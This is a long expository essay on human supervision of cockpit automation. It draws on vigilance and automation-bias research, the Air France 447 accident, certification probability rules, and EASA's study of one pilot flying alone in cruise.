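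Supporters can reply that the false expectation at San Francisco arose without anyone calling the automation a teammate, and that automation that announced its limits would have corrected it. That is a good argument for Pritchett's demands but a weaker one for the word "teammate", because a designer can specify and test all of the demands without using the word, and a crew that hears it may assume the machine has abilities it lacks.

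A simulator experiment could help settle this. Two groups of pilots would fly with the same assistant, one trained to treat it as a teammate and the other as a tool with listed limits. The assistant would then fail silently, and the researchers would compare how long each group took to notice.

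## Keeping the human able to notice trouble and take over

A clear display helps only a pilot who is paying attention to it and can still fly the aircraft. Hours of watching automation that works make both less likely. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes someone steering by hand as in the loop, and someone with neither control nor feedback as out of it. Supervisors are "on the loop", which Barshi considers the tricky position because they may have nothing to do for hours and then have to step in at short notice.

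### Why people miss failures in reliable automation

The half-hour limit on watching that Bainbridge cited goes back to experiments published in 1948 by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, after wartime radar operators had missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their performance declined, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement.

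Pilots have more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, and their lapses follow a different pattern. In a 2015 study, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring and found that their performance did not decline over time. Pilots missed things when another task interrupted them, and their minds wandered when nothing did. They often put off daydreaming until it would do little harm, but they daydreamed anyway if no such moment came.

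In a 2014 experiment, the same researchers had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation, the share of thoughts about planning and other wider aspects of the flight rose from 29 to 56 per cent, as designers hope. But when the flight was going to plan, 21 per cent of thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 per cent when it was going badly.

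Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability justifies. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested for it with 40 people on a simple computer flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between high (detecting 14 of 16 malfunctions) and low (9 of 16).

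After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose automation alternated in reliability. They caught about a third of the failures, while the alternating group caught about four fifths. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well at any level of reliability. Complacency therefore seems to come partly from the way busy people divide their attention, since they look less at whatever has given them no trouble.

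Even the "high" setting missed one malfunction in eight, which would be intolerable in an autopilot. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to cockpit conditions by including only one failure in a 30-minute session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what automation reports or recommends without checking other evidence. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied it in 1998 with 25 airline pilots in a simulator. A false message reported an engine fire while the engine's other indications were normal. The pilots who received the message shut down the engine, and about two thirds of them later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

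In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, so an airline cannot solve either problem by telling its pilots to concentrate.

### Seeing the data without understanding it

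Pilots who have been monitoring automation may also be slow to understand a failure they do notice. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide. They could still report what the displays showed, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less understanding.

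Endsley and David Kaber then studied 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While everything worked, automating the execution of decisions improved performance the most, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people handled failures worse. The harm was greatest once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting the action. This trade-off may be smaller for professionals in realistic settings, since Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. For a cockpit, the evidence favours automation that gathers and analyses information but leaves the pilot a real choice, at least where a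 pilot may have to take over.

### How much flying skill fades

Bainbridge predicted that monitoring would erode manual skill, and later evidence partly supports her. In another 2014 study, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising failed instruments.

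In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found a greater loss of manual skill. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours did. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can lose precision and still fly acceptably. Together they suggest that pilots should practice navigating and diagnosing as well as handling the controls.

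Long-haul pilots get very little hand-flying practice. The co-pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he hand-flew for five minutes during each takeoff and landing, he would have had 170 minutes of practice, less than 1 per cent of his flying time, all of it near the ground.

### The time budget for a takeover

A takeover succeeds only if it fits into the time available:

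time to notice + time to diagnose + time to choose + time to act < time until recovery becomes impossible

The reaction times that laboratories report usually cover only part of the left-hand side. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, found that people pressed a takeover button about one second after an alert. But in a 2014 driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers who took over from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A designer who allows only enough time to reach the control will make the mistake Boeing made with the 737 MAX.

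Diagnosis is the hardest part of a takeover to predict, so crews learn to postpone it. They first put the aircraft into a state that is safe whatever the cause, usually by setting a known pitch attitude and thrust, and then work out what happened. Only noticing the problem and stabilising the aircraft are then urgent.

### Air France 447, second by second

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times below come from the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

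| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The pilot flying announces that he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 4 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 | He reads out failure messages in no clear order, then notices the climb and asks for a descent |
| 31 | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
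| 46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The recording ends |

The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and for a few seconds after it began they could still have kept the aircraft flying by lowering the nose. They noticed the disconnection at once and the missing speeds within 11 seconds but never completed the diagnosis, so slow detection was not the main problem. In the causal sequence in BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a set of slides, the crew's failure to connect the missing speeds with the appropriate procedure comes after the blocked probes and the destabilising control inputs. No message stated that the speeds were unreliable, and one that gave a maximum speed may have made the crew fear flying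 too fast.

The pilot flying acted before either pilot had diagnosed the problem or chosen a response. The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and within seconds he had raised it to 11 degrees. BEA attributes his first pull to startle, amplified by a lack of practice at hand-flying at high altitude. It found no single explanation for why he kept pulling.

The cockpit alerts and displays also made it harder to recover from this mistake. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, competing with other sounds the pilots needed to hear. When the stall warning returned, the flight director was displaying a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so the crew had one cue to lower the nose and another to raise it. Later, the measured speeds became so low that the computers rejected them, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the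 speeds became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

The BEA notes that designers expected crews to respond to a stall warning within a few seconds, although a pilot might get one only a few times in a career. These co-pilots had practised approaches to a stall at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. Crews in earlier cases of lost airspeed had also mostly considered the stall warning irrelevant, so this crew's disbelief was not unusual, but their sustained climb is harder to explain by a common expectation.

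French courts have disagreed about who should answer for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies will appeal. If the ruling stands, an airline that relies on its pilots to take over may have to show a court that it trained them for the failure they faced.

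### Warning the crew before the autopilot runs out of authority

Many autopilots give little sign of difficulty until they disconnect. The autopilot on the Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived in 1985 had been using nearly all its available roll control to counter the effect of a failed engine. The captain disconnected it without realising how much control he would have to apply himself.

Eraslan and colleagues propose a way to see such a limit coming. Their "capacity for maneuver" measures how far each control is from its stop:

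remaining capacity = 1 − (control in use ÷ maximum control)

If the ailerons can move 20 degrees and the autopilot holds them at 8 degrees to counter ice on one wing, the remaining capacity is 0.6. At 16 degrees it is 0.2, although the aircraft may still be flying straight. In the first of two schemes the paper tests, the pilot takes over when the smoothed rate of change of this capacity is at least three standard deviations from its average in normal flight.

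Fifteen people, including one pilot, tried this with a joystick and a desktop screen. They had to keep a ball inside a moving circle, which represented following a commanded flight path. Fifty seconds into each run, the simulated aircraft became slower to respond. The alert to take over came immediately, 1.1 seconds later (when the capacity rule would trigger), or 5.5 seconds later. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

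| Takeover alert | Tracking error | Rise in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot alone | 478 | Not reported |
| Immediately | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, by the capacity rule | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

A takeover reduced the tracking error by up to 27 per cent, but the difference between 354 and 348 is too small to matter. The last column is less impressive than it looks because it compares the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. People who got the late alert took over after 6.6 seconds, so the autopilot was still flying, and performing poorly, for most of the period meant to measure the handover.

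Only three people took part in the test with a milder fault, and no timing had a clear advantage in the last column. The experiment supports alerting the pilot early, but it is weak evidence that waiting for the capacity rule is better than alerting at once. It also cannot show how airline crews would respond after six uneventful hours.

In the second scheme, the autopilot keeps flying a simulated F-16 with weakened control surfaces, and the supervisor uses a lever to set how much precision the autopilot should give up to keep the controls away from their limits. The researchers report smaller tracking errors and more remaining capacity. This scheme avoids a handover but requires the supervisor to judge quickly how severe a fault is. The paper does not compare the two schemes.

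An airliner could use the same measure for a graded transfer:

1. Show the crew how much control the autopilot is using, and in which direction.
2. When capacity falls quickly or reaches a set reserve, ask a pilot to hold the controls, with a message such as "Holding left roll, 80 per cent used".
3. Keep the autopilot flying until the pilot is applying the control it has been holding, so that the aircraft does not lurch.
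4. After the transfer, keep every protection that still has valid data, and tell the crew which ones have gone.

Air France 447 would have needed a different safeguard, because its autopilot lost its speed data within seconds while it still had plenty of control. The automation could have held a safe pitch and thrust while warning the crew that the speeds were unreliable. Freezing the last settings would not have been enough. BEA found that the autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly, so the thrust stayed locked at 84 per cent of engine speed when level flight needed 95 per cent. The designer would have to store safe settings for each weight and altitude.

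### Hand-flying and the FAA's guidance

The most direct remedy for fading skill is to fly by hand more often. The FAA issued safety alerts about hand flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by regulators, industry and researchers, recommended that airlines adopt a clear policy on managing the flight path. The FAA responded with a 2022 circular on flight path management, which it still lists as active.

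In the circular, the FAA advises that every pilot should be fully aware of the current and desired flight path and fully capable of flying it manually. It also advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights. It warns that policies dealing only with the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots, who should keep it, to the automation. The circular is advisory, so an airline may meet its training obligations in another way.

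The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-123 encourages pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and to practise using different combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle.

The case for more hand-flying rests mainly on comparisons between pilots with more and less practice, since nobody has shown that requiring or encouraging it reduces accidents. Hand-flying also increases the workload of the pilot monitoring, so crews should choose quiet conditions for it. More hand-flying on airline flights would not have given the Air France crew the practice they lacked, which was in handling the aircraft at high altitude. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot because aircraft at cruising altitude fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so pilots have to learn high-altitude handling in a simulator.

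Simulator sessions help less if pilots know what is coming. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well in the familiar training format, but less well and less consistently when the same events came as a surprise. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy with 20 pilots. Those who had practised unpredictable, varied control problems did better in a surprise test than those who had practised predictable ones. The sample is small, but an airline would have to do little more than rewrite its scenarios to make this change.

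### Helping pilots watch

Active monitoring gives the pilot specific tasks, such as calling out each mode change or comparing the altitude with the plan at set points. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, blamed inadequate procedures and poor training for monitoring failures on flights including Air France 447 and Asiana 214. But crews often don't follow the procedures they have. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman, who observed 60 airline flights for a 2010 NASA report, counted 899 departures from procedure, 391 of which concerned monitoring. Distraction and mind-wandering can also cause pilots to miss callouts, so an airline should assign few of them and place them where a missed change would be dangerous.

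Varying the work has better experimental support. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, which varies how much of the work the person does as a flight goes on. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy handed an automated engine-monitoring task back to some participants for ten minutes. After the automation resumed the task, they caught more of its failures than participants who had never had it back. The participants were not airline crews and the effect might wear off over a long flight, but an airline could test it by having pilots hand-fly or navigate for a short period before descent. Each return of control would add a mode change that has to be announced.

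Alerts can counter inattention. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated driving, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner after an alert they could hear or feel than after one they could only see. People took over later if they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Alerts alone were not enough on Air France 447, where the crew had plenty of them but no message with instructions on what to do. Designers who add an alert should therefore also decide which others to silence while it sounds.

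Designers can also have the aircraft monitor its pilots. Barshi notes that some cars already use cameras to detect when drivers look away or their eyelids droop. A similar system in the cockpit might have helped on Northwest flight 188 in 2009, when two pilots working on their laptops flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. It would have been less useful on Air France 447, where both pilots were awake and looking at their instruments, because a camera can measure where pilots look but not whether they understand what they see. Pilots may object to constant surveillance, particularly if the airline can use the recordings against them.

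If an airline can afford only a few of these measures, unpredictable simulator training and regular hand-flying seem the best choices. They prepare pilots to act after noticing a failure, which was the harder part for the Air France crew. To deal with inattention, designers should rely mainly on automation that reports its own difficulties, because even well-trained people cannot watch reliably for long.

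### The failures that crews catch

Experiments and accident reports concentrate on human failures, so they may make human supervisors look worse than they are. Pilots often reply that they fix problems every day and that nobody counts them. Pritchett's figure, that technical malfunctions occur on about 20 per cent of normal flights, supports this reply. It comes from the Line Operations Safety Audit, a programme in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

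Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used this figure in 2019 to estimate how often crews succeed. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If a fifth of the flights had a malfunction, crews dealt with about 48.8 million malfunctions. Even if human error caused 80 per cent of the accidents (about 310), crews managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for each one.

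This comparison shows how much accident statistics leave out, but not how many aircraft the pilots saved. Many malfunctions are minor, and automation or a spare system would have handled some of them without help. Nobody has measured what share would have destroyed the aircraft if a pilot had not intervened. If it was one in 10,000, crews prevented about 4,900 crashes in those ten years. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the errors caused.

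Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely, although most of those who heard a stall warning dismissed it and none applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. They may have succeeded through skill, or because the readings came back before their mistakes mattered. Airlines could find out which by studying flight recordings from successful takeovers as closely as investigators study crashes. They could measure how long each crew took to notice the problem and stabilise the aircraft, and how much time the crew had left.

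## Showing that the arrangement is safe enough

A manufacturer that relies on the crew to catch a failure has to convince a regulator that the crew will catch it. For large aircraft, that argument starts with the possible effects of each failure.

### Severity and allowed probability

Section 25.1309 of the United States airworthiness standards requires the applicant, usually the manufacturer, to work out how the aircraft's systems can fail and how badly each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The rule uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the regulators' guidance assigns numerical probabilities to them.

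| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit |
| Major | Much more work, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

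Regulators derived the last figure from accident records. They started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gives one per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

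Also, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely that failure is. This ban does not cover the milder categories, so it is important to rate severity correctly. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS, for instance, allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the system.

### What applicants may assume about pilots

An applicant can justify rating a failure as less severe by arguing that the crew will deal with it. Under the guidance, the pilots must have adequate information, and their response must not require exceptional skill or strength or keep them from other safety tasks. The applicant does not have to estimate how often crews would respond incorrectly, because the regulators consider such estimates impractical.

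Section 25.1302 requires the controls and displays of the equipment pilots use to give them what they need for their tasks, in a clear form. The equipment must also behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene. As far as practicable, it must let them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. The rule covers mistakes such as entering a descent angle when the autopilot is set to take a vertical speed, but not poor hand-flying or deliberate misuse.

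Applicants usually show compliance by combining analysis with simulator sessions in which pilots use the equipment. Those sessions can reveal a confusing display, but they involve too few pilots to measure how often a rare error occurs.

The FAA adopted section 25.1302 in 2013. Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX the year before, and new standards generally apply only to later applications.

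### Changes since the 737 MAX

In 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that changes an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and to explain how the system can fail.

The Act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps pilots prioritise warnings. Congress later exempted the last two MAX versions, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

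In 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309 and brought it closer to the European rule. The work behind the revision began long before the MAX accidents. The main addition concerns hidden failures, such as a backup valve that has jammed without anyone noticing. If a hidden failure and one more failure could together destroy the aircraft, the applicant must show that a further layer of protection is impractical. The hidden failures must have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure must also be low.

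These changes make it harder to overlook a system like MCAS, but they still let an applicant rate a similar function "major" on the assumption that pilots will respond correctly, which is the step that went wrong. If the regulator accepted that rating, a single sensor could still trigger the function. The NTSB's recommendation to test crews with every alert that might accompany the failure is the most direct remedy because it would check the assumption about pilots.

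### Why testing alone cannot prove one in a billion

Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove by flying alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate, then:

chance of no failures in *T* hours = e^(−rate × *T*)

For 95 per cent confidence, a failure-free record must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of occurring when the true rate is one in a billion. This gives:

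*T* = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

Jet airliners made 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016. At two hours a flight, that is roughly 490 million hours, so the whole world fleet would need about 60 years to complete the test. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993. Applicants therefore build the case from smaller pieces. They measure how often components fail and calculate the chance that several will fail together. For software, they claim no failure rate and instead follow a development process that gets stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

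A second calculation shows how much such a case may demand of the crew. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes unless the crew recovers. To keep crashes below one in a billion hours:

10⁻⁵ × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁹, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴

Here *p* is the share of failures from which crews do not recover, and it can be at most one in 10,000. This calculation is an illustration, not the regulator's method, since the guidance does not put a number on crew error. But an applicant that relies on the crew in such a case is implicitly claiming that *p* is within a limit close to this one.

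Demonstrating that figure in a simulator with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 surprise failures with no aircraft lost. The FAA does sometimes use a number for how often crews fail to cope when it assesses aircraft already in service. According to the congressional committee that investigated the MAX, an FAA analysis after the Lion Air crash assumed that one crew in 100 would fail. At that rate, the system in this example would cause 100 times the acceptable number of crashes.

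### The proposal to leave one pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. Long flights today often carry a third or fourth pilot so that everyone can rest, but two could be enough under the proposal.

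The makers argue that modern airliners already do much of what the second pilot does in cruise. An aircraft can automatically fly a collision avoidance manoeuvre or an emergency descent, for example. Airbus has worked with Cathay Pacific on the idea for the A350, and Dassault has designed its Falcon 10X business jet with it in mind. Pilots also already fly alone at times. European rules allow one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

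Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, oppose the plan. They argue that the second pilot catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if the first becomes ill. They also see a security risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed an A320, killing all 150 people on board. The unions accuse the industry of putting savings before safety. Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots and the unions represent people who may lose their jobs.

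EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre that included DLR. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the proposal with normal two-pilot flying, situation by situation, using a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments.

### The A320 experiment: waking the sleeping pilot

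In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel just after waking. They planned to test 20 pilots, but in ten months they found only ten, who made up five crews.

Five crews reported to an A320 simulator at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30 each captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. Two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours. A controller interrupted the other three after 67 minutes to announce that their destination had closed. Each captain woke the first officer, and three minutes later an engine fire warning went off. The two uninterrupted crews faced the same events later, when both pilots had been awake for about an hour.

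The interrupted crews pushed the engine's fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 minutes for the others. But one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so his captain carried out both pilots' tasks and checked his own work. Another captain said he had slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue when flying alone while the other pilot slept, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep themselves. One suggested that by the end of the rest period, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

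Ten pilots were too few for statistical tests. No crew flew the same trip with both pilots awake throughout, so the early start may explain much of the captains' fatigue. The researchers had also banned coffee and snacks, which pilots normally use to stay alert. However, the first officers whose rest was interrupted woke from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep at night would probably have affected them more.

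### The A350 experiment: deciding alone

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested workload and decisions with nine two-pilot crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone. For 15 minutes after being called back, the captain was supposed to watch without helping or making decisions, to allow for sleep inertia.

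In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious place to divert. Most of the lone pilots found the workload manageable, with a median mental demand of 3 out of 10. In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated and a second failed when the captain returned, and the median rose to 7.9. Ratings ranged from zero to 10, with two pilots at each extreme, so an average is a poor guide to how the next pilot would cope.

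In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain returned to duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He discovered the mistake only when he explained his reasoning to the captain. In another run, the lone pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because another alert sounded.

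Crews also had trouble with the procedure itself. In more than half the runs, the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up. Several called the wait artificial, particularly for the person responsible for the flight. In the medical scenario, five of the nine lone pilots did not call the captain until a diversion was unavoidable. Some pilots said that on a real flight they would hesitate even longer, because they would not want to wake a captain for nothing.

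Pilots feared that this pressure would grow if regulators let airlines plan longer duty days around the extra rest. A crew that interrupted a rest period might then be unable to reach the destination legally. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expect no financial benefit unless duty-time limits change, so the change needed to make the scheme profitable would also discourage pilots from asking for help.

The experiment was designed to find hazards and could not measure how often they occur. The captains had not slept, and both pilots knew the rest period would be cut short. Each run ended once the crew had chosen an airport. Even 18 safe landings would have ruled out only failure rates above about 15 per cent, which is far higher than one in 10,000. The result also depends on the aircraft, since several pilots said the same hydraulic failure would have been much harder to handle on an older Airbus.

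### What the second pilot does that equipment cannot yet do

A system that replaces a pilot's colleague would have to detect incapacitation as well as the colleague does. In a 1971 simulator study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A camera can measure how often a pilot's eyelids close, but Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Pilots may give no input for long periods in cruise, so a system that waits for a strange command could take much longer than a colleague to notice a problem. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

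Aviation medicine has a calculation that shows how much the second pilot contributes. Under the "1 per cent rule", a pilot may have up to a 1 per cent chance of sudden incapacitation in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of a flight is critical, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one critical case out of 100:

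10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

If nobody else can take over, the last factor disappears and the risk becomes 100 times higher. A sleeping second pilot is much better than none, especially in cruise, where the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for some minutes. The makers would have to show how much of that factor remains when someone must first detect the problem and wake the second pilot.

Sudden collapse is also rarer than subtle incapacitation. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Even if only one case in 100 mattered, such cases would still be about 20 times as frequent as the 1 per cent rule allows for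 sudden incapacitation.

Some emergencies leave little time to wake anyone. If the cabin loses pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time. A lone pilot also cannot leave the controls to use the toilet, and many participants in the A320 experiment thought two and a half hours was too long for that reason.

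The researchers found no adequate substitute for cross-checking. Software could check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot is about to shut down the correct engine, but not every decision. Pilots can check their own work, but someone who has misread a notice is likely to misread it again.

### The verdict on the proposal

Rutten, Zon and Roelen conclude that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is dangerous. They could not judge how well the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because the makers had not given them details.

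A lack of evidence is a sound reason to refuse approval for now, because the applicant has to show that the arrangement is safe enough. A maker that believes its alertness monitor is as good as a colleague can publish its detection times and false alarm rates.

EASA accepted the result and noted that the study took current cockpit design as its reference. Its rulemaking plan now focuses on developing "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring, for flights with two pilots. New ways of operating may follow if data from normal service show a safety benefit. This order is sensible because a second pilot is there to cope when the equipment fails, and each disagreement between the pilot and the equipment provides evidence about the equipment.

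In 2017, Randall Bailey and colleagues reported on a NASA simulator study, run with the FAA, in which airline pilots dealt with system failures in a full crew, in a reduced crew and alone. The pilots overcame the failures in every arrangement, but those flying alone had a much higher workload and rated their own performance and safety lower. Aircraft makers can cite the pilots' success, while unions can cite the higher workload and lower ratings. The study used a current cockpit designed for two people, so it does not show how well a pilot could manage alone in a cockpit designed for one.

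In 2014 Joel Lachter and colleagues at NASA also had the two pilots in each crew fly a simulator from separate rooms, as a first step towards supporting a lone pilot from the ground. The crews could do the job, but they preferred sitting together and were sometimes confused about who was doing what, since a pilot who cannot see a colleague reach for a switch has to ask.

### Jets that one pilot already flies

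Regulators already approve some small jets for a single pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24, the HondaJet and certain Cessna Citations. The maker must show that one person can handle the workload, and the approval depends on particular equipment, such as a working autopilot. Regulators accept the arrangement partly because fewer people are at risk on such aircraft.

Under the European standard for large aircraft, the maker must likewise show that the proposed crew is sufficient. Rutten and colleagues explain that the assessment covers flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, the aircraft's systems and command decisions. A separate operating rule requires two pilots on large airliners, so a maker could not introduce single-pilot airliners by meeting the design standard alone.

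Older accident data show why regulators are cautious. US records from the 1980s list 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely each time. The two kinds of flying differ in many other ways, and those small aircraft had nothing like today's emergency landing systems, but the difference in outcomes is hard to explain without the second pilot.

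In September 2026 the FAA issued a decision on single-pilot operation of Citation jets. People on both sides of the airliner debate may cite it, but its accident comparison cannot show what a second pilot would have prevented, because the jets in both groups were flown by one pilot. The comparison can show whether one group is more dangerous than the other.

### Why learned systems need different evidence

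A camera system that detects whether a pilot is drowsy would probably use a trained neural network, which does not fit well with the usual way of approving software.

For conventional software, developers write down what the program must do, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and test the program. The most critical software has to pass tests that exercise every decision in the code. If some code never runs during the tests, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

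A neural network can pass a check that every line of its code has been tested without that showing much about how it will behave. The code mostly multiplies and adds the same stored numbers in the same order, so a single picture may run nearly every line. The behaviour that matters depends on those numbers, which came from the training data. The requirement is also hard to break down. A person understands "Recognise a drowsy pilot", but nobody can write out which combinations of pixels should count.

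Assessors have to examine the data as closely as the code. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as night flying or pilots who wear glasses, and shows that the data represent all of them. Testers then try the system on examples that the developer kept out of training.

If a network makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent test pictures, its error rate is probably below one in 10,000. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so even one error in 10,000 would mean three or four an hour. Combining several pictures helps only if their errors are independent, but glare on a pilot's glasses can spoil hundreds in a row.

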